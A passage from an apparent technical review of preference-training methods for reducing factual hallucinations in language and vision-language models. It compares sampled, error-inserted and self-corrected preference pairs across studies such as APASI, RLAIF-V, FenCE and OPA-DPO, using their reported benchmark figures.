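Their own method, style-debiased DPO, also covers other differences, such as format and phrasing, by reversing the preference in pairs whose rejected response is also right. In one test, Llama-3 8B first learned 265 articles (mostly long stories) from synthetic text and then answered questions about them. The rejected response was also right in about two thirds of the pairs.

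Before preference training, the model answered 56.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the articles. With the same learning rate for each method and the best checkpoint from each run, ordinary DPO scored 56.0%, SamPO 57.3% and style-debiased DPO 59.2%. Ordinary DPO also made the answers shorter, which fits the explanation that it mostly learned style. SamPO's correction for length helped a little. The gap between SamPO and style-debiased DPO is uncertain because style-debiased DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 1.75 points across three random seeds.

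Even after the pairs with correct rejected responses were discarded, no combination of filter and learning rate beat the starting model by more than 0.6 points. The remaining pairs still differed in style, and the model could learn from that difference. On a second benchmark, about facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected responses were correct. Ordinary DPO reduced accuracy on it from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%, though with only one random seed.

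Correcting the loss doesn't guarantee answers of a sensible length. SamPO's answers shrank to two words, "Answer:" and a letter, while those of style-debiased DPO ran to about 200 words. With the new method, reversing most of the preferences made the ends of the chosen responses less likely, and the model repeated itself endlessly until the researchers excluded the end-of-text token from the loss. Even then, 14% of answers ran to the length limit by the end of training.

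These results don't transfer directly to sampled pairs for biographies. The same model wrote both responses in a sampled pair, so they don't differ in authorship. They can still differ in features that correlate with precision, such as brevity, caution and a preference for well-known facts. A model trained with DPO can learn any of these without learning which facts are true.

### Whether inserted errors avoid the problem

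If an editor replaces true details with false ones, the two responses make the same number of claims. The original Tarrant biography has eight correct claims out of ten, and the altered copy has six. When $T$ is the same for both, ranking by precision gives the same order as ranking by the number of correct claims, and F1@$K$ can't reverse it. The label therefore doesn't depend on length. The token counts may still differ slightly, because "Dvořák" may take more tokens than "Elgar", but over many pairs this matters only if the editor tends to choose longer or shorter words.

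Adding two false claims to a response with eight correct out of ten produces a copy with eight correct out of twelve. The rejected response in every such pair is longer, so the model can lower the loss by writing less. Deleting true claims has the opposite effect, and KnowTuning uses pairs of this kind to teach completeness. A trainer who wants both kinds of error could mix additions and deletions so that the chosen and rejected responses have the same average length.

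Rewriting the whole answer, as F-DPO's editor does, is riskier than replacing single words, because the edited copy can end up longer or shorter than the original. Comparing the average lengths of originals and copies before training would reveal such a difference.

Even perfectly matched pairs don't determine how long the trained model's answers will be. DPO can make both responses less likely, and the lost probability may go to answers that are shorter or longer than either. Balancing length in the loss doesn't prevent this either, as SamPO's two-word answers show.

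Matched pairs also can't teach a model when to leave something out, because both responses include the same kinds of detail. Llama-1's biographies improved largely because sampled pairs taught the model to leave details out. A comparison based on precision could therefore favour sampled pairs even if inserted errors taught the model more facts.

Suppose an untrained model gets 14 of 20 claims right. After training on sampled pairs, it drops four false claims and two true ones, leaving 12 correct out of 14. If it is trained on inserted errors instead, it still makes 20 claims but corrects two of them, so 16 are right. The first trained model has higher precision (0.86 versus 0.80), while the second has higher F1@20 (0.80 versus 0.71). The first makes two false claims and the second makes four, so a reader who cares only about avoiding falsehoods would still choose the first.

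KnowTuning's comparison with sampled pairs is ambiguous because its models made more correct claims per answer but also more false ones. A useful second test would be to ask both models for a fixed number of facts, so that neither could gain by saying less.

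## The same question in models that describe images

Researchers studying image-describing models have come closer to making the missing comparison than those studying biographies. They have trained the same starting model on sampled preference pairs and on inserted-error pairs, and scored the results on shared tests. The starting model is usually LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. It receives a picture and a prompt such as "Describe the following image", and writes a paragraph. Most of the hallucinations these tests count are objects that aren't in the picture, so a tester with a list of the objects in each picture can find false claims without a reference text or a web search.

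### Counting objects that aren't there

The usual measure, CHAIR, has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{answers with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

CHAIR-i is an error rate for objects, much like the error rate for claims in a biography. CHAIR-s is stricter because it counts a whole answer as hallucinated if it mentions even one invented object. It also depends heavily on the answer's length. If each mention of an object has a 4% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer that mentions 10 objects contains a hallucination 34% of the time, and one that mentions 15 does 46% of the time. Object HalBench is a common test that reports both forms.

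AMBER is a larger test, with 1,004 images and detailed lists of what they contain. It reports CHAIR per object and the share of answers with any hallucination. It also reports coverage, the share of the listed objects that an answer mentions. Coverage is a form of recall, so it shows whether a model has become more accurate by mentioning less.

### Reference answers with errors against ranked samples

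*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* sorts earlier methods into three classes by how they obtain their preference pairs. In "hallucination injection", the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one contains inserted errors. In "hallucination recognition", a person or a stronger model corrects the trained model's own answer. In "self evolution", the trained model writes both responses and a stronger model picks the one with fewer hallucinations.

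POVID and HALVA belong to the first class, and both used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. POVID's 17,000 pairs come from LLaVA's own instruction-training data, and HALVA has 21,500 pairs. RLAIF-V is the only method in the third class. LLaVA-1.5 writes the competing answers, LLaVA-NeXT judges them, and the process repeats over several rounds. The paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are:

| Training | CHAIR-s, Object HalBench | Answers with a hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
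|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| POVID | 50.7% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| HALVA | 41.4% | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0% | 16.2% | 50.4% |

RLAIF-V more than halved the hallucination rate on both tests and lost only 1.2 points of coverage, so the improvement didn't come just from naming fewer objects. The paper concludes that self evolution significantly outperforms the other two classes, and attributes this to its on-policy pairs.

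The result is striking, but it doesn't show that sampling is the cause. RLAIF-V differs from POVID in its chosen responses, images, judge and number of rounds, as well as in its rejected responses. Because RLAIF-V is the only method in its class, the comparison can't separate the effect of sampling from the effects of its other design choices. HALVA's scores also come from its own paper, while the other rows are from new tests of released models.

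POVID and RLAIF-V also appear in the comparison tables of Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, and of Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*. All three papers report CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Source of the scores | Untrained | POVID | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* | 55.7% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
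| Lu and colleagues | 51.0% | 33.6% | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 52.7% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

RLAIF-V beats POVID in every comparison, by 13 to 35 points. One paper reports that POVID removed 9% of the faulty answers, while the others report 34% or 37%. The papers also disagree on how much data RLAIF-V used, with one listing 16,000 pairs and another 83,000. The ranking of the two methods seems reliable, but a ten-point gap between scores from different papers means very little.

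Lu and colleagues also list SIMA, which should be in the same class as RLAIF-V. In SIMA, the model ranks its own sampled answers with the help of reference answers. Its CHAIR-s was 41.6% with 17,000 pairs, worse than POVID's 33.6% with the same number. Ranking the model's own samples therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than inserting errors. The quality of the ranking probably matters a lot.

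### Inserting the model's own kind of error

APASI, by Lu and colleagues, is the strongest case for insertion in this literature. They designed it to address the objection that inserted errors aren't the errors the model makes. They started from three tendencies in LLaVA's hallucinations. The model invents objects that often appear alongside the real ones, relies more on language patterns than on the picture, and makes most of its errors towards the end of an answer. In their own check, 68% of the invented objects were among the five that most often appear with an object actually in the picture.

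APASI builds each pair without any outside model:

1. LLaVA describes the picture, and this description becomes the chosen response, errors included.
2. A program collects the objects named in all the descriptions and counts how often each two appear together.
3. It picks about a fifth of the sentences for replacement, usually one. The first sentence is exempt, and later ones have a higher chance.
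4. It selects an object that often accompanies those in the rest of the description but that the description doesn't mention.
5. It writes an opening such as "There is a table", and LLaVA completes the sentence without seeing the picture.

In one example, a man stands in a courtyard with a kite. The rejected response falsely adds, in a sentence typical of LLaVA, that there is a table nearby, "possibly for holding the kite or other items".

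With 23,000 pairs, APASI lowered CHAIR-s from 51.0% to 38.1%, still a worse score than POVID's. With 130,000 pairs it reached 23.2%, close to RLAIF-V's 20.8%. The order is the same on AMBER, where the share of invented objects was 7.8% before training, 6.0% with the smaller set, 3.5% with the larger set and 2.8% for RLAIF-V. So inserting errors can work nearly as well as ranking sampled answers, at least with many more pairs than in the first comparison. The extra pairs take little work to make because nobody has to check them. Building the 23,000 pairs took under three hours on eight graphics processors, less than half as long as training.

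A second version trained for three rounds, with new descriptions each round, and the share of replaced sentences fell from 60% to 40% to 20%. It reached 31.7% without any new pictures. Lu and colleagues also added POVID's 17,000 pairs to their 23,000, which gave 34.9%. They present this as a gain over 38.1%, but their table lists a lower figure, 33.6%, for POVID alone.

### Which inserted errors work

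The ablations are more useful than the headline scores because they vary the inserted errors while keeping the model, the pictures and, in all but one case, the chosen responses the same.

| Inserted errors | CHAIR-s, Object HalBench | CHAIR-i, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 51.0% | 7.8% |
| APASI, 23,000 pairs | 38.1% | 6.0% |
| sentence position chosen evenly | 39.7% | 6.0% |
| a random absent object | 44.4% | 7.0% |
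| only the object's name replaced | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| no object supplied to LLaVA | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| reference answer as the chosen response | 38.1% | 5.9% |

The scores in the first column may be imprecise. Many of the paper's Object HalBench scores are multiples of 1/63. For instance, 38.1% is 24/63, 44.4% is 28/63 and 66.7% is 42/63, while 38.1% is impossible with exactly 300 or 500 answers. If those tests used about 63 answers, each score has a standard error of about six points, and the standard method and the random objects differ by only four answers. The untrained model's 51.0% isn't a multiple of 1/63, so it may come from a different set. The AMBER scores are safer to rely on, and they mostly show the same pattern.

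Inserting random objects as errors tests the prediction that rejecting a likely error helps more than rejecting an unlikely one. Training on these errors achieved 44% of APASI's improvement on AMBER and 51% on Object HalBench. The prediction held, but rejecting errors that the model would seldom make still helped considerably.

The part that remained has at least two possible explanations. Training against one invented object may make others less likely too, through the shared parameters. The model may also have learned to recognise the inserted sentences by their form, since they all begin with one of 21 stock openings, such as "In the background, a … can be seen". A model that avoids these openings will introduce fewer objects, real or invented. The openings can't explain the advantage of inserting likely objects over random ones, because both versions used them.

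Replacing single words barely changed results on one test and made them slightly worse on the other. In the paper's example, the kite becomes a car, so the man holds "a car with long streamers". LLaVA would never write this, so learning to reject it doesn't teach the model to avoid describing tables that aren't there. The problem is that the edited sentence is absurd, not that the edit is small. The result therefore doesn't count against pairs like the Tarrant one, which also swap single words, because "born in Bristol" fits its sentence as well as "born in Leeds".

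The worst result came from letting LLaVA write the replacement sentence without giving it an object to describe. It often wrote something true, such as that the kite was flying high in the sky, so the model was trained to reject a true sentence. Lu and colleagues say this makes the pairs invalid. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the model became much worse than before training. Perhaps the rejected sentences mostly elaborated on objects already in the description, while the chosen ones introduced new objects, so the model learned to introduce more of them. In the standard version, the rejected sentence always introduces a new object, so the same mechanism would teach the model to introduce fewer.

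This raises the question of whether APASI makes LLaVA more accurate or just makes it say less. Lu and colleagues report that cutting the fifth sentence from the untrained model's answers lowers CHAIR-s from 51.0% to 37.0%, slightly below the score of the model trained on 23,000 pairs. The trained model probably learned more than to stop early. Its score on MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose from 62.3 to 66.7, and the sample answers in the paper are not much shorter. But the paper doesn't report coverage, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from omission.

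APASI also never checks the picture. It requires that the inserted object be missing from the description. If LLaVA overlooked a table that was in the picture, APASI could insert the table as an error, and training would then discourage a true statement.

### Drawing errors out of the model

Two methods from 2026 get the model to make its own mistakes instead of having a program write them. In Yang and colleagues' method, a detector finds an object in a picture, such as the sink in a kitchen, and masks it. The model then describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the object, the picture goes into the training set.

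The model next describes these pictures one sentence at a time, and the detector checks which objects are present. Two possible next sentences form a pair when they follow the same text and only one mentions an absent object. This is a sampled pair because the model wrote both sentences, but it is as precise as a pair made by inserting an error because the preceding text is identical. The paper tests each feature separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its third measure is how often the model mentions a masked object when describing a separate set of doctored pictures.

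| Training pairs | CHAIR-s, Object HalBench | Answers with a hallucination, AMBER | Masked object mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| whole answers | 12.5% | 16.9% | not reported |
| single sentences, random object masked | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| single sentences, pictures that mislead the model | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

Training on pairs of whole answers produced most of the improvement on the two standard tests. Training on pairs of single sentences helped further, which fits the gains that Gu and colleagues got from masking wrongly labelled sentences. Single sentences also yield several pairs per picture, so part of the benefit may come from having more data. Choosing pictures that mislead the model helped least on AMBER and most on doctored pictures, the kind the model had trained on.

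In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) present HalluVL-DPO, a method that targets questions with a false premise, such as what colour a chair is when the picture has no chair. To make a preference pair, they have the model answer with a correct hint about what is or isn't in the picture, and again with an incorrect hint. The first answer is the chosen response and the second is the rejected one.

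Giving a hint for only one of the two responses badly distorted their lengths. For descriptions by Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model, the chosen responses averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these descriptions alone made the model's captions more than 70% shorter. Giving opposite hints for the two responses fixed the imbalance, with averages of 106 and 103 tokens. Inserting a false sentence into a finished description, much as APASI does, also fixed it and kept the chosen responses long, with averages of 173 and 172.

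The final training set adds another kind of inserted error to all of these. For some questions about objects that are in the image, another language model rewrites the correct answer with a wrong detail, such as changing a skyline's blue and white lights to red and yellow. Khayatan and colleagues compared these pairs with hint-induced pairs for the same type of question by leaving out one kind at a time while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Leaving out the rewritten answers hurt results more across all the benchmarks in that comparison.

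This is a point in favour of errors written by another model, but the alternative was weak. Both kinds of error were artificial, and those written by another model were more varied. For these questions, the misleading hint suggests that a visible object is absent, so the rejected response wrongly denies that it is there. That isn't a typical mistake either, since the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B always accepted the premise of questions about objects that were present.

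On ordinary captions, the full mixture cut LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 53% to 12%. In Khayatan and colleagues' own test, the share of false premises that LLaVA rejected rose from 6% to 84%. But it also began rejecting true premises. On CP-Bench, another test with true and false premises, it accepted only 76% of the true ones, down from 100%.

The experiment also trained each model on pairs generated by the other. LLaVA's pairs helped Qwen2-VL less with false premises than Qwen2-VL's own pairs did. Qwen2-VL's pairs helped LLaVA with false premises but lowered its accuracy at recognising objects. Khayatan and colleagues take this as support for training a model on its own text. Both models still improved on their starting points, so their errors overlap enough for one model's pairs to help the other.

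### Keeping errors out of the chosen response

When the model writes both responses, the better one may still contain mistakes. Yu and colleagues address this by training a classifier to judge whether a whole answer is free of hallucinations. Its inputs include the picture, the question and a correct answer. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the chosen one must pass the classifier while the rejected one must fail. They drop the prompt if all the responses pass or all fail.

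The process repeats with new samples after each round of training. The loss gives more weight to pairs whose answers the model can't yet tell apart. It gives less to pairs the model already gets right and to pairs it gets badly wrong, which may be mislabelled. Yu and colleagues report that the method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's average hallucination rate by 79.5% on Object HalBench and by 50.8% on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images.

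The strict rule excludes every prompt on which the model always fails, so it can't correct errors that appear in every sample.

### What could carry over to biographies

A model that describes a picture has two sources of information, the picture and its expectations about what usually goes together. Yang and colleagues write this as a sum. If $z = 1$ means that the model claims an object is present, $v$ is the picture and $x$ is the text so far, then

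$$\log\frac{p(z{=}1 \mid x,v)}{p(z{=}0 \mid x,v)} = \log\frac{p(v \mid z{=}1,x)}{p(v \mid z{=}0,x)} + \log\frac{p(z{=}1 \mid x)}{p(z{=}0 \mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the picture, and the second is the model's expectation. Suppose the expectation puts the odds of a sink in a kitchen at 9 to 1, and a picture without a sink counts 3 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 3 to 1, so the model's description includes a sink 75% of the time. If training makes the same picture count 27 to 1 against a sink, the figure falls to 25%. Training has given more weight to the picture while leaving the expectation about kitchens unchanged, and the added weight applies to every new picture.

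A model writing a biography from memory has no image $v$. If it expects Ilona Tarrant to come from York, nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The nearest equivalent to the image is the model's own uncertainty, which training might teach it to heed, but that is a weaker signal than a photograph. The large reductions in these image studies are therefore poor predictors of what to expect in biographies. Lu and colleagues list errors of world knowledge as something APASI doesn't model.

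APASI's way of producing plausible errors doesn't transfer directly either, because it depends on hiding the picture. A trainer could instead ask the model for Tarrant's birthplace many times and insert its most common wrong answer. The trainer would need to check that the answer is wrong, which seems important because APASI's inserted sentences did damage when they happened to be true. Placing errors late seems less important. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are wrong more often, but favouring later sentences made no difference to APASI's AMBER score.

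In APASI, reference answers worked as well as LLaVA's own descriptions when used as the chosen responses. This probably won't carry over to text-only models, because the picture contained the facts that the references stated, and the references came from data that LLaVA had already trained on. In *FLAME*, training on chosen responses that drew on Wikipedia passages made biographies much less accurate.

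Yang and colleagues' single-sentence pairs look easier to adapt. A model can write several possible next sentences of a biography, and a checker with access to Wikipedia can pick a true one and a false one. Yu and colleagues require a completely correct answer, which is harder to get because fully correct biographies are much rarer than fully correct sentences. If a model gets 80% of its claims right and its errors are independent, about 41% of its four-claim sentences would be fully correct.

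## Correcting the model's own errors to make the chosen response

A trainer can correct the errors in one of the model's own answers, rather than insert errors into a good one. The corrected answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. In theory this combines the strengths of the other two methods, because the rejected errors are ones the model really makes and the two responses differ mainly where one of them is false. The main weakness is that the model may be unlikely to write the corrected text itself.

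### From a sample to a checked correction

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt.
2. A checker splits the answer into claims and finds the false ones.
3. An editor deletes, softens or replaces each false claim.
4. The checker examines the edited answer, including any new text.

The last step needs a definition of a good correction. In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) require a correction to be fluent and fully supported by the evidence, to resolve every error, and to keep as much of the original as possible. They warn that scores based on word overlap can reward an editor for changing nothing. They train their own editor partly on true statements into which a program has inserted false details, so inserted errors can be useful even to a trainer who prefers to build pairs by correcting the model's own errors.

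Suppose the model writes that Ilona Tarrant "made her first recording, of the Elgar concerto, in 1974", and the correct year is 1976. The three possible edits teach different things:

| Edit | End of the chosen response | First difference from the rejected response | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | "of the Elgar concerto." | a full stop instead of a comma | leave out the date |
| softening | "of the Elgar concerto, in the 1970s." | "the" instead of "1974" | give a vaguer date |
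| replacement | "of the Elgar concerto, in 1976." | "1976" instead of "1974" | give the right date |

The simplified model of a DPO step from the "violin" example gives a rough idea of the effects. Suppose the model adds a date 70% of the time before training. If the correction deletes the date, one step raises the logit of the full stop by 1 and lowers that of the comma by 1, so the model then adds a date 24% of the time. The pair contains no information about the right year. If this change generalizes to other biographies, the model will also omit dates it would have given correctly.

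Softening a false date to "in the 1970s" keeps some information, and a checker would count the new claim as correct. A hedge such as "possibly in 1974" is a worse edit, because the false date stays in the chosen response and the model mostly learns to add "possibly".

The effect of replacement depends on how much probability the model already gives the correct answer. If it gives the wrong year, 1974, a probability of 0.40 and the correct year, 1976, a probability of 0.20, the same step raises 1976 to 0.50. If 1976 starts at 0.001, it rises only to 0.004. The probability of 1974 still falls to 0.20, but the other wrong years now share about 0.80, so the model makes one particular mistake less often and others more often.

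### Edited and sampled biographies compared

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, compared edited answers with ranked samples on biographies. They first trained a checker called FenCE, which reads a claim and some source documents, writes a short critique, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverified. They trained it on public collections of human verdicts, used Llama-3 70B to add critiques, and kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the human one.

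FenCE is a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B. On a benchmark of ten datasets, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, up from 66.4% before training and close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

The model being trained corrects its own response, one passage at a time. When FenCE finds a false claim, the model first labels that claim true, false or "unknown" without any sources. It deletes the claim if the label is "unknown" and otherwise rewrites it using FenCE's critique. The model then continues from the corrected passage, which reduces the chance that one error leads to another.

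FenCE scores the original and revised answers together. It first trains the model to imitate the top-scoring answers, then applies DPO with those as the chosen responses and any lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. Most of the resulting pairs don't match an answer with its own correction. With five originals, five revisions and three top-scoring answers, there are up to 24 pairs, and at most three of them do.

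The researchers trained on biographies of 400 people and tested on 100 others. These are the results for Llama-3 8B with FenCE as the checker in every trained version:

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.8 | 17.2 | 49.0% |
| imitation of the best samples | 21.2 | 16.5 | 43.7% |
| DPO, corrected answers against originals | 20.7 | 14.4 | 41.1% |
| DPO, ranked samples | 20.1 | 12.9 | 39.1% |
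| DPO, samples and corrections ranked together | 20.0 | 11.1 | 35.6% |
| the same, with "unknown" claims deleted | 20.4 | 10.8 | 34.6% |

Corrected pairs alone did slightly worse than sampled pairs. They also did worse when the untrained model did its own checking, by 1.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.9 for Llama-2. But the methods differ in more than the source of the chosen response. Ranking uses every possible pairing of the samples and starts with a round of imitation, while correction gives only one pair per sample.

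Adding corrections to the ranked samples lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points, which is the study's best evidence for editing. It suggests that corrections are most useful as a source of better responses to use as the chosen ones, which the trainer can compare with many flawed answers instead of just the original.

The paper's abstract reports a 7.0-point lead over the best existing method for Llama-3, but that method used the untrained model as its checker. When FenCE checks the answers for both methods, the lead is 4.5 points, so about a third of the reported advantage comes from the better checker.

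More rounds of revision kept making the chosen responses more accurate, but the trained model's accuracy stopped improving after the third round.

### Minimal edits need a suitable loss

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the general idea of learning from small edits. Llama-3 8B Instruct answered 32,000 varied prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Each pair, called a contrastive revision, had the revised answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Two other sets of pairs served as comparisons. In one, GPT-4 Turbo ranked two sampled answers, and in the other, it wrote the chosen response from scratch.

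They also tried a loss called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l)\big).$$

Unlike DPO, this loss directly rewards raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is −0.24 if the chosen response's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 5. If they fall by 5 and 15 respectively, which DPO scores the same, the loss is worse, at −0.20.

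The table shows the change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each figure is an average over 18 checkpoints of one training run.

| Chosen response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's answer | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 |
| the better of two samples | +0.6, +2.7 | 0.0, +2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −6.9, −4.4 | −2.7, −12.0 |

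Revisions did no better overall than ranked samples with ordinary DPO, but they had the best averages on both versions with APO-zero. This fits the earlier worry that DPO can make both responses less likely when they are similar. In these DPO runs, the rewards for both responses started high and then fell.

Comparing the first and last rows helps separate the effect of editing from that of using a stronger writer. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen response in both, but revising the model's answer worked far better than writing a new one. The paper's best-known result, a gain of 7.65 points, comes from the best single checkpoint, which the researchers picked by its score on the same test.

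The edits were larger than the name suggests. On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of the distinct tokens found in either, compared with 39% for two separate samples. The Tarrant pairs are much closer, differing by a word or two. The revisions also weren't limited to factual errors, so the study is only indirect evidence about biographies.

### Correction and insertion on the same task

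In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried both directions of editing on the same language models, using the task of turning hospital notes into instructions for patients going home. GPT-4 made reference summaries worse for one set of pairs and improved summaries written by a small model for the other. The table gives F1 scores for how well the medical terms in the trained models' summaries matched those in the reference summaries.

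| Model | Imitation of references | DPO, GPT-4 damages the reference | DPO, GPT-4 corrects a model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.8 | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 35.5 | 36.8 | 33.0 |

Both kinds of pair helped GPT-2, but the corrected pairs made Llama-2 worse than it had been after imitation. The comparison favoured insertion in at least two ways, so this isn't a clear win for it. The errors that GPT-4 corrected came from the small model, not from Llama-2. The score also increases with similarity to the reference summaries, which were the chosen responses only in the insertion pairs.

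The corrections were also poor. A doctor and two medical students compared original and edited summaries for ten samples, and on average preferred GPT-4's corrected version only 27% of the time, so many of the labels may have been wrong. The editor was also instructed to add or omit medical details according to their importance, rather than to falsify or correct them. The study is therefore mostly about choosing what to include, although its scores are meant to measure factuality.

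GPT-2 did better when trained on the corrections with a loss that treats changed and unchanged words separately (34.4) than with DPO (33.6). Llama-2 still did poorly with that loss, scoring 32.0. So the loss may matter for small edits, but it can't make up for unsuitable corrections.

### Human corrections to image descriptions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false parts of an image-describing model's answers. Correcting is often easier than ranking, because annotators may not agree on which of two long, flawed answers is better. A correction also gives the model the right answer, such as the time on a clock, when both sampled answers get it wrong.

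The team collected about 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Of the corrections, 41% involved objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The rest involved attributes, actions and other errors.

RLHF-V gives the corrected words more weight than the unchanged ones. It replaces the log-probability of an answer in DPO with

$$\frac{1}{|u| + \gamma|c|}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big],$$

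where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. In an answer of 80 tokens with 10 corrected, setting $\gamma = 5$ raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 12.5% to 42%. Dividing by the total weight keeps longer answers from having an advantage.

The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench. When people checked a more varied set of answers for errors of every kind, the share with errors fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Not all of this improvement came from the corrections. The team also stopped cropping training images, which can remove an object that the text mentions, and trained the model on human-labelled questions about pictures. They report that training on these questions alone significantly reduced hallucinations.

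### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, which classes RLHF-V as "hallucination recognition", objects that the corrected text is often off-policy. Its remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), trains the model to write such text before DPO starts:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, rates how badly each sentence hallucinates, and makes minimal changes to the false ones.
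3. LLaVA learns to imitate both the reference answers and the corrected ones.
4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The chosen responses are the references and the corrections, and LLaVA's original answers are the rejected ones.

OPA-DPO, with 4,800 examples, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on AMBER that contained a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6%. RLAIF-V, which ranks the model's own samples, reduced it to 16.2%. But OPA-DPO also reduced coverage of the objects in the picture more, from 51.6% to 47.9%, compared with 50.4% for RLAIF-V.

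The ablation removes only the fine-tuning step. The table also includes the fine-tuned model before DPO. The last column shows the rate calculated by assuming that each step removes the same proportion of faulty answers as it does alone.

| Model and test | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
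| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 16.3% | 20.1% |

Adding the fine-tuning step cut the rate by 43% to 53% compared with DPO alone. Much of this reduction is the ordinary benefit of imitating good answers. But in three of the four rows, the combination did better than expected from the separate effects, which supports the idea that fine-tuning also makes DPO more effective.

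A second test gives more direct evidence that the model can benefit from rejecting its own errors without becoming much more likely to write the corrections. The researchers measured the average log-probability of the tokens in 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed it, while the full method raised it substantially. Yet DPO alone removed about a third of the 7B model's faulty answers on AMBER.

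OPA-DPO's lead over ranked samples is less certain. Its loss has two extra parts, one that makes the model rely more on the image and one that discourages lowering the probability of the chosen response. Without them, the 7B model's rate on AMBER was 16.2%, the same as RLAIF-V's, and 15% of its answers got stuck in repetition. On Object HalBench, removing both parts left the share of faulty answers at 13.0%, still below RLAIF-V's 16.0%, but more than doubled the share of mentioned objects that were false.

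### Corrections that the model doesn't know

The main objection to corrected pairs is that a replacement may be true but not something the model has learned. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on poorly memorised facts made a model worse at separating what it had learned from what merely sounded plausible. A model trained to write "1976" without having learned the year may start supplying an exact year for every cellist. *FLAME* reports a similar result from using biographies based on retrieved passages as chosen responses.

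One option is to delete such claims. In the biography experiments, deleting claims that the model labeled "unknown" gave a lower error rate than replacing every false claim. The difference was 1.0 points with one preferred answer per prompt, 1.3 with three and 0.8 with five. All three differences favor deletion, but they could easily be due to chance, since each comparison used the same 100 test subjects.

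The test for unknown facts is also imperfect because it checks the false claim instead of its replacement. If the model is confident that Tarrant made the recording in 1974, it will label that claim true. The procedure then inserts 1976, even if the model has never learned that date. A better test would be to ask the model for the year 20 times and use the replacement only if it appears among the answers.

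*EAVer* corrects its fact-checking model's wrong verdicts only when the evidence the model has already gathered is enough to reach the right ones. It also makes about as many corrections in each direction, with 405 from "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 the other way, so the model can't lower the loss just by rejecting more claims. Correcting biographies only by deleting claims creates a similar problem, because it rewards shorter answers.

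The risk of guessing may be smaller than the objection implies. Replacing every false claim still lowered Llama-3's error rate by 3.5 points compared with ranking samples alone. Perhaps a few replacements in the model's own answer do less harm than a biography full of unfamiliar details. After training with the deletion rule, the model also wrote less about obscure people and refused more often to write about them, which is the opposite of guessing. The researchers don't report whether replacing every false claim had the same effect.

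The other reply, fine-tuning on the corrections first, has little support for biographies. It works in OPA-DPO because the picture contains the facts. A biography prompt doesn't contain them, so fine-tuning on the corrected year "1976" teaches the model nothing about when other cellists made their recordings. *FLAME* included the same step, and it didn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

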